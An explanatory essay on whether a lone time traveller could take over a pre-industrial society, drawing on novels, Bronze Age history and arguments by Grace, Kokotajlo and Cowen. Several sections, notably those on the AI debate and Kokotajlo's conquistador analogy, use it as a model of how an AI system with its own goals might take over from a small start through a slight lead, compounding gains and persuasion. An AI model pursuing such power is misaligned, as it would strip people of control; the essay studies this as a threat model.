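# The time-traveller thought experiment: could one inventor change the balance of power in a pre-industrial society?

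## The question and where it comes from

In the time-traveller thought experiment, a person with modern knowledge arrives in a pre-industrial society, such as a Bronze Age kingdom or medieval France, and has to make a life there. The question is how much power that person could gain or give to somebody else. Novelists have explored it since the nineteenth century, and bloggers often discuss it for fun. Since about 2020, people who disagree about whether a capable AI system could take over the world from a small start have also argued over it as a test of their claims.

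The newcomer is the person, real or imagined, who arrives in a society with knowledge or skills it lacks. A patron is a local ruler or institution, such as a king or a monastery, that protects, pays and uses the newcomer. The balance of power is the relative ability of rival rulers, states or groups to impose their will on one another. A newcomer could shift it while remaining a servant, by making one king's army better than his neighbour's. Takeover is a far stronger result, in which the newcomer's side gains lasting control over rivals that were at first far larger. The definition refers to a side because nobody supposes that one person could control a kingdom alone.

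### Five settings that change the answer

The question cannot be answered without specifying who travels, what they carry, where and when they land, how long they have and what would count as success. Two people can argue about it at length before they notice that they have made different assumptions about these details.

The answer depends partly on the traveller's skills and preparation. A blacksmith would arrive with different skills from a marketing professor, and a blacksmith who had spent a year learning the language would be in a different position again. In 2020 Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, wrote about the thought experiment on her blog, world spirit sock puppet. One commenter who thought world conquest possible granted that only the right sort of person could manage it, and only after preparing well. Another thought the difference between one person and two dozen was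 greater than the difference between two dozen and a million. This is at least plausible for the early weeks, when a lone traveller has nobody to keep watch or nurse them through a fever.

The question also leaves open what the traveller brings. The economist Tyler Cowen considered a traveller with no baggage in the 2008 Marginal Revolution post *Time travel back to 1000 A.D.*, after a reader asked for survival tips in case he landed in medieval Europe with only his clothes and his knowledge. Other readers suggested bringing spices from the grocery store (which one thought would be better currency than gold), textbooks, and a rifle with plenty of ammunition. Each of these changes the problem. A metallurgy textbook removes much of the need to remember, and a rifle is very useful until the cartridges run out. Any traveller would also carry germs and meet local ones to which they have no immunity,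 so the journey could kill the traveller or the hosts.

Place and date determine the newcomer's resources, such as ore, coal, harbours and a ruler with money, and how far ahead the newcomer is. Commenters under Grace's essay disagreed about whether an earlier date helps. One, who believed the newcomer could conquer the world, thought it hurts, because with worse technology the armies would take longer to reach everywhere. Another thought it helps, at least back to the beginnings of established metalworking, because the gap in knowledge is wider. On this view, Louis XIV or a similar king in 1700 would hear of the inventions and find a way to copy them. Both can be right, because a newcomer who only wants to beat the neighbours needs a wide gap in knowledge more than fast ships.

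The believer in conquest allowed about twenty years for a newcomer starting in 1700, and thought two hundred might be enough even in the Stone Age. Nobody lives two hundred years, so the question then becomes whether the newcomer could found a dynasty or a school that would keep to the plan. It might not, since heirs tend to have their own aims.

Finally, success has the widest range of possible meanings. The newcomer might survive, grow rich, gain the ear of somebody important, conquer a region or rule the world. Achieving one of these is weak evidence about the next, since a prosperous brewer may never come to the notice of a king. Grace started with a different measure. She and her boyfriend had been wondering whether a person sent back a thousand years could gain more social power than the same person has today. That bar is low for most people but very high for a serving prime minister.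 Ruling the world can also involve different degrees of control. A commenter remarked that the Roman Empire involved a good deal of local rule, so a newcomer who wanted only taxes and perhaps conscripts could manage with much looser control than one with complicated plans for how people should live.

Cowen's case shows how much the answer depends on the scenario's assumptions. His traveller, who wants only to stay alive, is unprepared, carries nothing useful, and lands at a random spot in what is now France, the Low Countries or Germany, sometime between 800 and 1200. Cowen advised him to hope he has a gold wedding ring, keep quiet, find somebody to take him in for a few days or weeks, and then look for work with the local church. Cowen thought the man's labour would be worth little even after he learned the language. Economics would not help, and nobody could read the notation if he proved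 Euler's theorem from memory.

A commenter on Grace's essay thought a traveller could succeed at conquest, but had in mind someone with rare political gifts who had prepared for the journey. This traveller would need weapons only a little better than the local ones, and only for the best troops, and would have decades to win first a region and then, with that region's army, everything within reach. The two verdicts, farmhand and emperor, are compatible because they concern different travellers. Cowen was not asked about a trained conspirator, and the commenter never claimed that a marketing professor in his ordinary clothes could succeed. One of Cowen's readers held both views, writing that a year's warning might give the traveller a chance while a sudden departure would be pretty hopeless.

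Once the settings match, the argument turns to a better question, which is how much preparation can achieve. Grace doubted that even someone who regularly builds bicycles at home could make one worth riding in 1200. If she is right, the gap between the two travellers is narrower than it looks.

### What a Bronze Age kingdom was like

Cowen's medieval Europe is fairly familiar. The Bronze Age is less so, and some of the newcomer's assets would be worthless there, while others would be more valuable.

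The Bronze Age in the Near East and the eastern Mediterranean lasted from roughly 3300 to 1200 BC. The kingdoms people usually have in mind belong to its last few centuries: Egypt, Babylonia, Assyria, the Hittite state in what is now Turkey, and the smaller palace states of Mycenaean Greece. In many of them the palace was the centre of economic life as well as the ruler's house. Its officials collected and stored grain, wool and oil, and issued them as rations to soldiers, weavers and smiths. Nearly everybody else farmed, and a farming household produced only a little more than it ate. That small surplus limited how many people a king could spare for any project, including a newcomer's, and a bad harvest lowered the limit.

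Bronze is about nine parts copper to one part tin. In the Bronze Age, copper was fairly plentiful, and Cyprus exported a great deal of it. Tin was scarce and came from very far away, some of it probably from Central Asia. A merchant ship that sank off the south coast of Turkey around 1300 BC carried about ten tonnes of copper and one of tin, close to the proportion needed for bronze. A king whose enemies cut the tin route would soon have trouble arming his men. Iron ore is much more common than tin, and smiths of the period already knew iron as a rare metal, so cheap iron is an obvious thing for an imagined time traveller to offer.

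The prestige weapon was the light chariot, drawn by two horses and carrying a driver and one or two fighting men. Chariots needed good joiners, trained horses and constantly drilled crews, so in practice only a palace could keep many. The scribes of Ramesses II claimed, perhaps with some exaggeration, that the Hittites brought thousands to the battle of Kadesh in about 1274 BC. Foot soldiers were more numerous and much cheaper.

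Very few people could read, with one in a hundred a common guess, because the scripts had dozens or hundreds of signs and took years to learn. A newcomer therefore could not spread an idea by writing a pamphlet. Some modern skills would also fail to impress those who could read. Several of Cowen's readers thought Arabic numerals were the traveller's best hope in the Europe of AD 1000, where few people knew them. But Babylonian scribes had used place values, in base sixty, well over two thousand years earlier, and could solve what are now called quadratic equations.

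The strongest rulers wrote to one another as brothers, while lesser kings each paid tribute to one of them and sometimes changed sides. The great kings also lent each other physicians and craftsmen. There was therefore a balance of power that a newcomer might upset, and rulers were used to employing foreigners with useful skills.

### The idea in fiction

Novelists had worked through many of these settings long before anyone seriously debated the question. TV Tropes' *Giving Radio to the Romans*, a fan-written catalogue of such stories, has well over a hundred entries. Three of them cover most of the range.

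Most later versions of the story descend from Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889). Its hero, Hank Morgan, is a superintendent in a Connecticut arms factory who says he can make guns, boilers and engines, and who wakes in sixth-century England. He escapes burning at the stake because he happens to know the date of an eclipse, becomes the king's chief minister, and within a few years has telephones, schools and factories running. Twain gives him exactly the right trade, a faultless memory, a patron almost at once and no serious trouble with tools or materials. Because the book is satire, Twain had no need to explain where Morgan got supplies such as copper wire. Morgan fails for political reasons. The Church turns the country against him, and his last few dozen followers kill about twenty-five thousand knights with electric fences and machine guns, but are then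 trapped behind the corpses.

In L. Sprague de Camp's *Lest Darkness Fall* (1939), lightning sends the archaeologist Martin Padway to sixth-century Rome, which the Goths rule and the emperor Justinian is about to attack. Padway knows the history and can get by in Latin. He begins by making brandy, which has no military value but earns him money and a place in society. Only some of his later projects work, and he fails to make working gunpowder. He eventually changes the course of the war, though by then he has spent much of the book on loans, bribes and Gothic politics.

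Poul Anderson's *The Man Who Came Early* (1956) is a rebuttal to the idea that a lone time-traveller could transform an earlier society. An American soldier stationed in Iceland is sent back to the Viking age. Anderson avoids the language problem, since Icelandic has changed little, and lets the man keep his pistol, but the soldier still fails. He proposes making compasses but, as TV Tropes recounts, doesn't know where to find magnetic ore. He proposes bigger ships, and the Icelanders answer that these could not land where there are no harbours. He kills a man with the pistol, breaks a law he does not understand, and dies an outlaw.

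Padway and the soldier arrive in such different societies that their stories are not an optimist's and a pessimist's answer to the same question. Padway has a city around him, with bankers, metalworkers and a court in need of help. Viking-age Iceland had no king, no towns and hardly any surplus, so the soldier could not have found a rich patron even if he had been a far better engineer. Anderson's choice of place matters as much as his choice of hero. An author also decides which experiments succeed, so the stories are better as lists of obstacles than as evidence about whether anyone could overcome them.

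The best-known version set in the Bronze Age is S. M. Stirling's Nantucket trilogy, in which the whole island arrives in 1250 BC with its inhabitants, including a professor of ancient languages. The arrival of a community that size is very different from the arrival of one man with a pistol. Stirling also covers disease. One person with a cold in the first party to reach the mainland starts an epidemic that kills huge numbers of Native Americans.

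### How the question reached the AI debate

Katja Grace's 2020 essay on world spirit sock puppet connects the old time-travel game to the newer argument about AI. The host of the AXRP podcast episode *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) introduced her as a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, and described her surveys of when AI researchers expect superhuman machines. In the essay, she reported that people she knew had been discussing a claim that some humans, if sent back in time, would have a chance of taking over the world. She and her boyfriend found this implausible. In the comments, the person who believed the claim explained that it mattered to them because it bore on how easily an advanced AI with its own goals could do the same.

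The time traveller resembles such an AI system in that both start with unusual knowledge or ability and almost nothing else. If one well-prepared person could take control of a continent using knowledge alone, an AI system might be dangerous even without vast resources or an overwhelming lead. But if that person would more likely be killed or end up working as a clerk, then knowledge is worth much less without the tools and people to apply it, and an AI system that starts small looks easier to contain.

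Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published by AI Impacts in February 2020, had already drawn on real conquests for the same dispute. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued against the view that an AI system starting out in a laboratory with little money would need godlike abilities, enough to outmatch the rest of the world combined, to take over. He said Cortés and Pizarro had won without such abilities. But they landed with armed companies and horses, so the lone time traveller is a harder case for Kokotajlo's side. The commenter on Grace's essay who believed in conquest conceded that one person would have much more difficulty than Cortés did.

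## The case that one prepared newcomer could take over

The fullest defence of the lone conqueror is a long comment by the believer in conquest on Katja Grace's essay *Cultural accumulation*, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2020 (GreaterWrong, 2020). Daniel Kokotajlo almost certainly wrote the comment, since it draws on the same conquistadors as his talk that June and reaches the same conclusion about AI. Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts and later OpenAI, and now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. The comment is informal and covers some steps of its argument in only a sentence, so those steps need examples before anyone can judge them.

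### A small lead and a few good troops

Grace had argued that modern machines depend on tools that depend on earlier tools, with too many layers for one person to rebuild. Kokotajlo agreed, but he thought a newcomer could take over without modern industry, because they would only need to be slightly ahead of their neighbours.

European gunsmiths in 1700 already made rifled barrels, whose spiral grooves spin the bullet and keep it on course. Armies made little use of them because soldiers took too long to ram a tight-fitting ball down the barrel. By the late 1840s, French officers had a bullet that slid in loosely and expanded when the gun fired, which let infantry hit men at several hundred yards instead of about one hundred. The bullet is a piece of lead with a hollow base, so a newcomer who remembered the design could explain it to a gunsmith in an afternoon, though they might spend months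 getting the size right.

Only the best troops need the new equipment, which helps a great deal in a poor society, where a king's workshops might produce a few thousand rifles over several years but not fifty thousand. Bronze Age kings did something similar with their chariots. This part of the argument is weaker where sieges decide wars, because excellent riflemen cannot starve out a city any faster than ordinary ones.

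The newcomer's side then takes its own region and uses that region's soldiers and taxes against the next. In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which the conqueror persuades people to obey. People tend to obey whoever they expect everybody else to obey, so a conqueror gains by looking like the obvious choice (game theorists call this a Schelling point). The conqueror also has to beat rivals in battle, but not all at once. Each victory brings allies for the next, and some rivals join without a fight.

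A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk suggested that conquest might spread like a disease. An epidemic grows as long as each patient infects more than one other person. Once a conqueror's advantage passes some threshold, the extent of the conquests might similarly depend more on the number of people to conquer than on the size of the advantage. Suppose that each victory multiplies the force available for the next campaign by some factor, after losses and garrisons. Ten victories would make the force nearly sixty times as large if the factor is 1.5, but would shrink it to about a third if the factor is 0.9. This compounding is the best reason to think that a slight lead could be enough, provided that it keeps the factor above one.

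Another commenter on the talk doubted that it would, because a conqueror has to leave troops behind and cannot easily turn the conquered into soldiers. Someone answered that if ruling territory usually cost more than it brought in, no city would ever have built an empire. The doubter accepted this but asked why nobody, then, has ever ruled the whole world. One reply was that messages take longer over greater distances, more languages get in the way, and the rulers' own side is less united once its enemies are weak and far away. If so, the factor falls as the empire grows, and a newcomer might conquer a large region quite quickly and then stop.

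Kokotajlo thought the newcomer would need rare political talent and long preparation. He also thought one person would be much worse off than a few hundred, who would know more between them, bring more equipment, look more impressive and be harder to kill. His evidence that small groups can win at all comes mostly from the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, and he warned at the start of his essay on them that he was not a historian.

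### Knowing that a thing can be done

Even a small lead requires the newcomer to make something the locals cannot, largely from memory. Kokotajlo thought this easier than it sounds because rediscovery is much easier than discovery. He wrote that someone who knows a thing is possible is 90 per cent of the way there, and someone who also remembers what it looked like and roughly how it worked is 99 per cent of the way. He presumably meant the figures loosely.

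The telescope supports this case. In 1609 Galileo heard that somebody in the Netherlands had made distant objects look near by putting lenses in a tube. He had a working telescope within weeks and a far better one by the end of the year. But he lived near Venice, where he could get good glass, and he could test a pair of lenses in minutes.

Porcelain is a counterexample to Kokotajlo's estimate, which implies that people who know a thing is possible and exactly what it looks like have very little left to do. Europeans had handled Chinese porcelain since the Middle Ages and badly wanted to make their own, but nobody in Europe made true hard porcelain until about 1708, when experimenters in Saxony found a suitable clay and a way to fire it hot enough.

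Kokotajlo mentioned Damascus steel as a technique that the world had lost, but another commenter corrected him. Researchers now have a good idea of how smiths made it, and the method depended partly on small impurities in the iron ore. On the current explanation, the mines with the right ore ran out, and the smiths' usual methods stopped giving the same result. The smiths still failed when the ore changed, even though a lifetime of work had taught them far more than any time traveller would know.

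Kokotajlo's claim is therefore false where the difficulty is an ingredient that nobody knows to look for, trials that take months, or tools that do not yet exist. A small percentage of the original work can also still be a lot of work. If an invention originally took a thousand working years, 1 per cent of that is ten years, which a newcomer with assistants could manage, but if it took a hundred thousand, 1 per cent is a thousand years.

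He reasonably answered that the newcomer does not need to recover everything and can choose what to attempt. Someone preparing for the journey could also practise each recipe with old tools and drop the ones that failed. That would remove much of the uncertainty about method, but the traveller would still have to find the right ore on arrival.

### Twenty-seven doublings

Kokotajlo's two estimates, twenty years starting in 1700 and two hundred starting in the Stone Age, imply very different speeds of growth. He described the task as crossing about eight orders of magnitude, from one person to a hundred million. We can measure the speed this requires in doublings. Since 2²⁷ is about 134 million, growing from one person to a hundred million takes just under 27 doublings.

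Twenty years then allows nine months for each doubling, so the newcomer's following must grow to two and a half times its size every year. Two hundred years allows seven and a half years for each doubling, or growth of a little under 10 per cent a year. A party of three hundred would start with eight doublings already complete. Those eight are probably the most dangerous, because one stabbing or fever could end the project at that stage.

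About 600 million people were alive in 1700, so using that figure instead of a hundred million adds two or three doublings. The Stone Age population was only a few million, which removes four or five. These corrections don't change the result much, because doubling or halving the population estimate changes the count by only one doubling.

The faster pace has at least one near precedent. Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher in southern China who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations, began to preach in 1843 that he was the younger brother of Jesus. By about 1860 his Taiping state ruled roughly thirty million people. Growing from one person to thirty million takes about 25 doublings, which in his case came roughly every eight months. He had no technological lead over the Qing government he was fighting. But he shared a language and many grievances with his followers, and the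 Qing destroyed his state in 1864.

The Qing themselves are a better model of a takeover that lasted. Nurhaci, a minor chieftain in Manchuria, went to war in 1583 with, according to tradition, about a hundred men and thirteen suits of armour. His descendants took Beijing in 1644, controlled all of China by 1683 and ruled it until 1912. Chinese generals who changed sides did much of the fighting, which fits Kokotajlo's account of conquest. Growing from a hundred men to well over a hundred million subjects takes about twenty doublings. The family did it in a century, over four generations, at about five years per doubling. That is faster than Kokotajlo's Stone Age figure requires and far slower than his figure for 1700.

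There may be a limit to how large an empire can grow. A forum commenter on Kokotajlo's talk made a rough estimate that large pre-modern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached about 110 million but split within a generation. The limit had risen by 1700, when the Qing and the Mughals in India each ruled more than a hundred million people. It would hardly matter in the Bronze Age, when the world had perhaps fifty million people and most of them lived beyond the reach of any army.

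Steady doubling is also a poor description of how people usually gain power. A newcomer who wins the full confidence of a king with a million subjects makes the equivalent of twenty doublings at once, although the kingdom still belongs to the king. If winning that confidence takes five years, the newcomer needs fewer than seven more doublings in the remaining fifteen years, or one every two years or so. Alexander the Great kept up about that pace for a decade, going from a kingdom of perhaps a million people to an empire of perhaps thirty million, which his generals divided after he died. A newcomer who gets the use of a kingdom early could therefore conceivably take over within twenty years, but that is very hard to believe of one who has to recruit followers a few at a time.

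### Whether an earlier date helps

Kokotajlo thought that an earlier date would hurt the newcomer's chances. In 1700 ships regularly sailed from Europe to Asia and the Americas, whereas a Bronze Age conqueror would have to develop ocean-going ships before trying to conquer other continents. The commenter who disagreed with him gave more weight to how far behind the rivals would be.

This disagreement comes from the claim that a slight lead is enough. If it is, a wider lead helps the newcomer little, and most of the time goes to covering distance. But if rivals copy new weapons quickly, a slight lead disappears within a few years. The newcomer then needs further inventions in reserve, and arriving at an earlier date leaves more of them to introduce.

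However, knowing more than the locals is useful only if they can make what the newcomer describes. A traveller to 1300 BC knows about three thousand years of later weapons, but the local smiths work in bronze and could make almost none of them. A gunsmith in 1700 has good steel, files and screws, and could make many things nobody has thought of yet. The newcomer may therefore have a greater practical advantage in 1700, even though the gap in knowledge is smaller.

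The commenter who preferred early dates seems to have recognised some of this. Their newcomer needs a settled period, to survive long enough to get rich, and a place with iron, coal, good farmland and access to the sea. They considered Augustus and several other rulers, chose Charlemagne, and then dropped him in favour of fourteenth-century Venice or seventeenth-century Japan. These are late choices for someone who thinks that earlier is easier, but both places had excellent craftsmen. Japan's rulers also kept nearly all foreigners out for much of the seventeenth century, which would have made it harder for rivals abroad to copy anything.

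### Governing at a distance

If the newcomer's armies keep winning, somebody has to govern the territory they take. When a commenter asked how good communications would have to be, Kokotajlo guessed that they would not be much of a constraint, because European empires held colonies all over the world when news travelled no faster than a sailing ship. He did think the newcomer would need some form of writing, and that clay tablets were probably not enough without paper or something like it. On that view Egypt, which had papyrus, would be a better base than Babylonia. He may have been too strict, since the Incas governed perhaps ten million people with knotted cords and relay runners.

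Another commenter was more worried about the governors than about the speed of the post. A European king had some idea of how a man he sent to govern part of India would act, because he knew what kind of upbringing the man had had. The newcomer would have to appoint people whose upbringing was completely different from the newcomer's own. In the commenter's example, the newcomer writes to a subordinate that morale needs to improve, and next hears that he has killed a lot of people and put their heads on poles at the city gate. The newcomer writes back in horror, and half a year later gets a bewildered reply that this was obviously the thing to do. Other governors might start wars with one another or sell the newcomer's technology to enemies. The commenter did not think the governors were stupid, and said they might understand parts of their own world better than the newcomer did.

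Kokotajlo accepted that these difficulties were real, but said that colonial kings had quite often faced all of them and had still conquered other peoples.

Colonial history answers the worry about slow messages better than the worry about upbringing. In 1546 rebel colonists in Peru killed the Spanish viceroy. The crown sent another official with the power to grant pardons, and by 1548 he had won over most of the rebels and recovered the country. This worked because the colonists were Spaniards, who wanted pardons and titles that only a Spanish king could give. A newcomer would have nothing similar to offer a rebellious governor, except perhaps the next invention.

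The commenter suggested founding schools and training teachers, but expected the lessons to change as they passed from person to person. The Ottoman sultans did something similar when they took boys from Christian villages and raised them as soldiers and officials of the dynasty. This worked well for a long time, but a boy needs ten years or more to become a useful governor, which is at least half of the twenty years Kokotajlo allowed.

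The two also judged success by different standards. Kokotajlo was thinking of AI systems, and he cared mainly about people losing influence, even if the system that took it later lost control to another. The commenter doubted that "game over" described even colonial rule, given where formerly colonised peoples are today, and wanted to know what control would mean for whoever supposedly had it. That question matters more for a time traveller. If the governors kept the new weapons and the conquered land but ignored the newcomer, the defeated kingdoms would be no better off, but the newcomer would not have taken over.

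## The case that one newcomer could do little

Kokotajlo was replying to an essay on world spirit sock puppet in which Katja Grace doubted that a newcomer could make much of anything. Grace began with how little most people understand the things they use. A person from 2020 has lived among machines that nobody in 1200 knew were possible, but probably has only a vague idea of what a bicycle looks like. Grace guessed that such a person could not even make a nutcracker on short notice, and added that people in 1200 probably had nutcrackers already.

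### Specialists and their tools

Specialists divide technical knowledge among themselves, so a society can run on machines that few of its members understand. Somebody knows what bicycle chains are made of and what goes wrong if the links are a slightly different shape. Grace therefore imagined sending back a person who regularly builds bicycles at home. She tentatively guessed that this expert, with help from local craftsmen, could use wood, cast iron and leather to show people in 1200 the idea of a bicycle. But it would not ride well, because the expert would lack the machines that make bicycle parts and would not know how those machines work. Even the cast iron would have been hard to get, since hardly anybody in Europe was casting iron in 1200.

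Grace's objection rests on tool dependence, meaning that making a thing requires other made things, which require others in turn. She chose the bicycle because it is unusually close to simple lumps of metal. She did not think an engineer in 1200 could introduce microwave ovens or make much progress towards silicon chips, because the tools needed for these depend on too many layers of earlier tools.

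The history of the bicycle mostly supports her guess. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technology, traced it to a machine that the German baron Karl von Drais built in 1817. It had two wheels, a wooden frame and iron tyres, and the rider pushed it along with his feet, at up to twelve miles an hour. A good wheelwright in 1200 could probably have made one. Bicycles had pedals by the 1860s, but the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so makers enlarged the wheel to gain speed, until the rider sat dangerously high. The chain-driven bicycle succeeded only in 1885, and the inflatable tyre arrived in 1888. Crawford thought better metalworking and inflatable tyres were probably necessary for a bicycle that would sell widely, though not for the early experiments.

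He also found that inventors had spent centuries on the wrong design, a four-wheeled carriage that people could drive with ropes or treadles, which was too heavy. Grace's expert would know to skip that work, but might still get no further than Drais's machine, perhaps with pedals. The machine would also have few customers, since lords had horses and peasants had no money to spare.

### Moving all of 2020 to 1200

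Grace then made the problem easier by supposing that all of 2020 society moves to 1200, including its experts on metal, electricity and factories. Together they know everything anybody in 2020 knows, so specialisation is no longer an obstacle. She thought they might still fail, because they know how to make modern things with modern tools but would have only medieval ones.

On her account, people in 1200 know how to use their tools to make more of the same. Over twenty years they work out how to make the tools of 1220, and teach their children to use those. The children have no reason to learn how to make or use the tools their parents have replaced. If this happens in every generation, people in 2020 inherit excellent tools and instructions for using them, but no record of how people developed the tools.

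Screws show how the loss could happen. In a family of toolmakers, the grandfather might make a screw by wrapping a strip of paper slantwise round an iron rod, scratching a line along its edge and filing out the groove by hand. His daughter fits his best screw into a lathe, where it draws a cutting tool steadily along a fresh rod, so that each new screw copies the old one. She teaches her son to run the lathe but not to file a screw by hand. The son uses lathe-cut screws to build a machine that makes hundreds an hour. His screws are far better than his grandfather's, but every method he knows requires a machine that already contains a screw.

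The son could probably rediscover the filing in a week or two. But a modern factory depends on thousands of such steps, and some took much longer to find. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that software has the same structure. Programmers use a compiler to turn code into instructions a machine can run, and they normally build each new version of the compiler with the previous one.

Grace asked her readers whether all this was true, and it partly is. One commenter replied that 2020 has plenty of historians and archaeologists who study old methods, and that people still know how to smelt bronze. Some of the instructions also survive in writing. In the early twelfth century, a monk who called himself Theophilus described how to make glass, cast bells and harden files. Such books leave out much of the tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and find hard to put into words or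 drawings. But a whole society would have enough hobbyists and spare workers to recover a lot of it.

Food would be a more urgent problem. About 7.8 billion people were alive in 2020, roughly twenty times as many as the farms of 1200 fed, and they would arrive without tractors or fertiliser. Even a much smaller party would need many of its experts to work in farming and construction, as another commenter remarked.

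Commenters differed widely on how long the recovery would take. One thought that a lack of ideas and customers had delayed past inventions at least as much as a lack of tools, so people who knew the answers could shorten each twenty-year step to one year. The 41 steps between 1200 and 2020 would then take about four decades. Another guessed three to ten generations, or very roughly 75 to 250 years, even if everybody in a medieval society had a modern education and there were no wars. This commenter argued that making cheap steel requires a converter, a huge vessel that itself contains tonnes of steel. That overstates the difficulty, because early converters were largely wrought iron, but nobody in 1200 could make large iron plates either. Both figures are guesses that assume a whole society working on the problem, and one person would first have to recruit and train that society.

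### What a modern worker is worth

Grace asked what a newcomer could make, while the economist Tyler Cowen asked what anybody would pay for. On Marginal Revolution, he judged the traveller by marginal product, the extra output an employer gets from one more worker, which largely determines what the employer will pay. A marketing professor in the year 1000 would add about as much as any other worker, or rather less, because the others know how to salt pork and thatch a roof.

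A reader then asked how far back a modern person could go and still make a living. Cowen replied in *Chris Scoggins, marginalist* (Marginal Revolution, 2008) that 1700 would not be much easier for him than 1000. Even in London he would struggle to find a patron and would probably earn a subsistence wage. He expected to do better only after the late 1800s, by teaching and writing. He considered trading on his knowledge of the future, but he would need money to start, and he did not know how small an investment the markets of 1815 would accept. He thought his best option in most periods was to be "a shyster of some kind".

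He concluded that "complementarity really matters". Two things are complements when each is worth more alongside the other, as a radiologist and a scanner are. Most modern skills are valuable because of the machines, colleagues and customers around them, and a traveller leaves all of these behind. Expertise may make this worse. A chip designer earns more than a plumber in 2020 but depends on many more things that did not exist in 1200, so the plumber would probably be more useful there.

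Cowen expected to survive if he avoided the plague and a few other diseases, because he thought that people, including the poor, naturally give strangers temporary help. The economist Arnold Kling (2008) replied on the blog EconLog that no poor family could afford to feed Cowen. Kling believed that a subsistence wage bought about two-thirds of the calories that modern people are used to, so the hosts would soon throw the "ravenous monster" out. The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether pre-modern people might have eaten more than we do, to fuel hard labour and keep warm. Kling answered that the economic historian Robert Fogel thought they had eaten less and could not work as long.

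If Kling is right, a guest with a modern appetite eats one and a half local portions, and a household of five would need 30 per cent more food to keep him, which would be hard to spare in a bad year. But the guest could eat less. Ten kilograms of body fat would cover a shortfall of a thousand calories a day for about eleven weeks, long enough for him to last until the next harvest or get to a monastery. Hunger is therefore more a reason for him to start work quickly than a reason to expect him to die early.

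Kling also thought many modern people would be big enough to frighten the locals. This is more plausible for 1700 than for 1000. Skeletons suggest that men in northern Europe averaged about 173 centimetres around the year 1000, several centimetres taller than in the eighteenth century.

### The first months

The newcomer has to explain an invention to somebody before it can matter. One of Cowen's readers on Marginal Revolution, who claimed to be a linguist, expected an average learner to need more than five years to speak the local language competently. Another thought somebody with a good ear who already knew Latin and Italian could be understood within a couple of months. The difference matters because five years is a quarter of the time Kokotajlo allowed for conquering the world.

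The same readers disagreed about disease. One expected unfamiliar germs to kill the traveller within a fortnight, while another thought that vaccinations and descent from survivors of the same diseases would give enough protection. Measles vaccination would help, but people do not inherit their ancestors' immunity to most infections, and few people born after the 1970s have been vaccinated against smallpox. No childhood vaccination would make the water safe to drink. Plague is a smaller worry than Cowen supposed, since Europe had no major outbreak between the eighth century and 1347.

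A newcomer who stays healthy is still a stranger with no family. According to one reader, access to the courts around 1000 depended on belonging to the local community, and the victim's relatives usually brought a killer to justice. Nobody would do this for the traveller. This is compatible with Cowen's faith in charity, because people can feed a stranger for a week without letting him settle, own land or follow a trade. Cowen's advice to try the church makes sense, because most western monks followed a rule that required them to welcome guests. But another reader noted that monasteries generally expected a gift of land or money from anyone who wanted to join, so the traveller would more likely become a servant than a monk.

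Many readers feared that villagers would burn the newcomer as a witch. Cowen thought this unlikely, and for the year 1000 he was right. Churchmen then mostly treated belief in witches' powers as superstition. The great witch hunts came in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when a clever stranger might have had more to fear.

Even a newcomer whose invention succeeded could lose it or its profits. One reader warned that, without a noble protector, any official could take an invention and the tax collectors would take the profits. Simple inventions are also easy to copy. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton from its seeds, was simple enough that plantation owners built their own copies by hand. As Crawford recounts, Whitney lost most of his royalties, even though he had a patent and a modern legal system, which the newcomer would not have.

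The newcomer must get past these obstacles one after another, so moderate risks add up. If there are five obstacles and the newcomer has a four-in-five chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past them all is about one in three. With even odds at each, it is one in thirty-two. The obstacles are not really independent, since somebody who speaks the language well will find it easier to make friends and avoid giving offence, so learning the language first is probably the most useful preparation.

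### What preparation removes

A year or two of study would deal with much of Cowen's case. The traveller could learn Latin, get every available vaccination, read about local manners and learn to thatch a roof. Grace's remark about bicycles and nutcrackers applies only to people who have never tried to build either.

Her argument about lost methods is harder to answer, but preparation weakens it too. A specialist who learns to work with medieval tools before leaving is recovering instructions that earlier generations threw away. One of Grace's commenters thought that somebody who knew bicycles well and was willing to apprentice with a blacksmith could introduce them 600 years early, or perhaps 550 if the work took a lifetime. The commenter meant this as encouragement, but it also suggests that one dedicated expert might produce only one good invention before dying, and bicycles would not be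 enough to conquer France.

Preparation cannot supply missing materials, other people's labour or a place in society. The traveller would also compete with people who had practised their trades since childhood. One of Cowen's readers doubted that anyone who had only read about medieval war or commerce could beat people who made their living from them. The reader recommended becoming a clerk, because calculation was perhaps the one skill in which an ordinary modern person would surpass a medieval expert.

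Kokotajlo could accept nearly all of this, since his newcomer needs only slightly better weapons. Grace's argument is very strong against microwave ovens but much weaker against a bullet with a hollow base. It does more to narrow the range of inventions a prepared newcomer could use than to show that there are none. Cowen's argument applies however advanced the invention is, because a gunsmith with a better bullet still needs somebody to pay for the rifles.

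### Knowledge that needs few tools

Some inventions needed almost nothing except the idea. In *Is innovation in human nature*, the economic historian Anton Howes gives the example of the flying shuttle, which John Kay added to the loom in 1733. Weavers had passed the shuttle through the threads by hand for thousands of years. Kay put a wooden box at each side to catch it and attached a string that jerked it across, which made weaving much faster. Howes says Kay had no special skill and needed no science. He concludes that people often fail to innovate because it never occurs to them. A newcomer who already thinks of innovating would therefore have an advantage.

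Competitors pirated Kay's patent at once, and angry weavers threatened his life and drove him to France. His shuttle would also have done less good in 1200. Spinners already needed many hours to make the thread for one hour of weaving, so a faster loom would soon have run out of thread.

Mathematics is a better candidate, because the newcomer can carry it in memory and a rival cannot copy a method by looking at the answer. One of Grace's commenters argued that her account fits technology best, science less well and mathematics least, since mathematical knowledge depends very little on the tools available. The commenter thought a clever modern person could make a rather good career as a mathematician in 1200, but admitted that many adults forget what they learned at school and that medieval mathematicians would be better at proofs in the style of Euclid. Cowen's objection about notation is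 less serious than it sounds, because people can see that a bookkeeper gets the right total faster than everybody else without understanding Euler's theorem.

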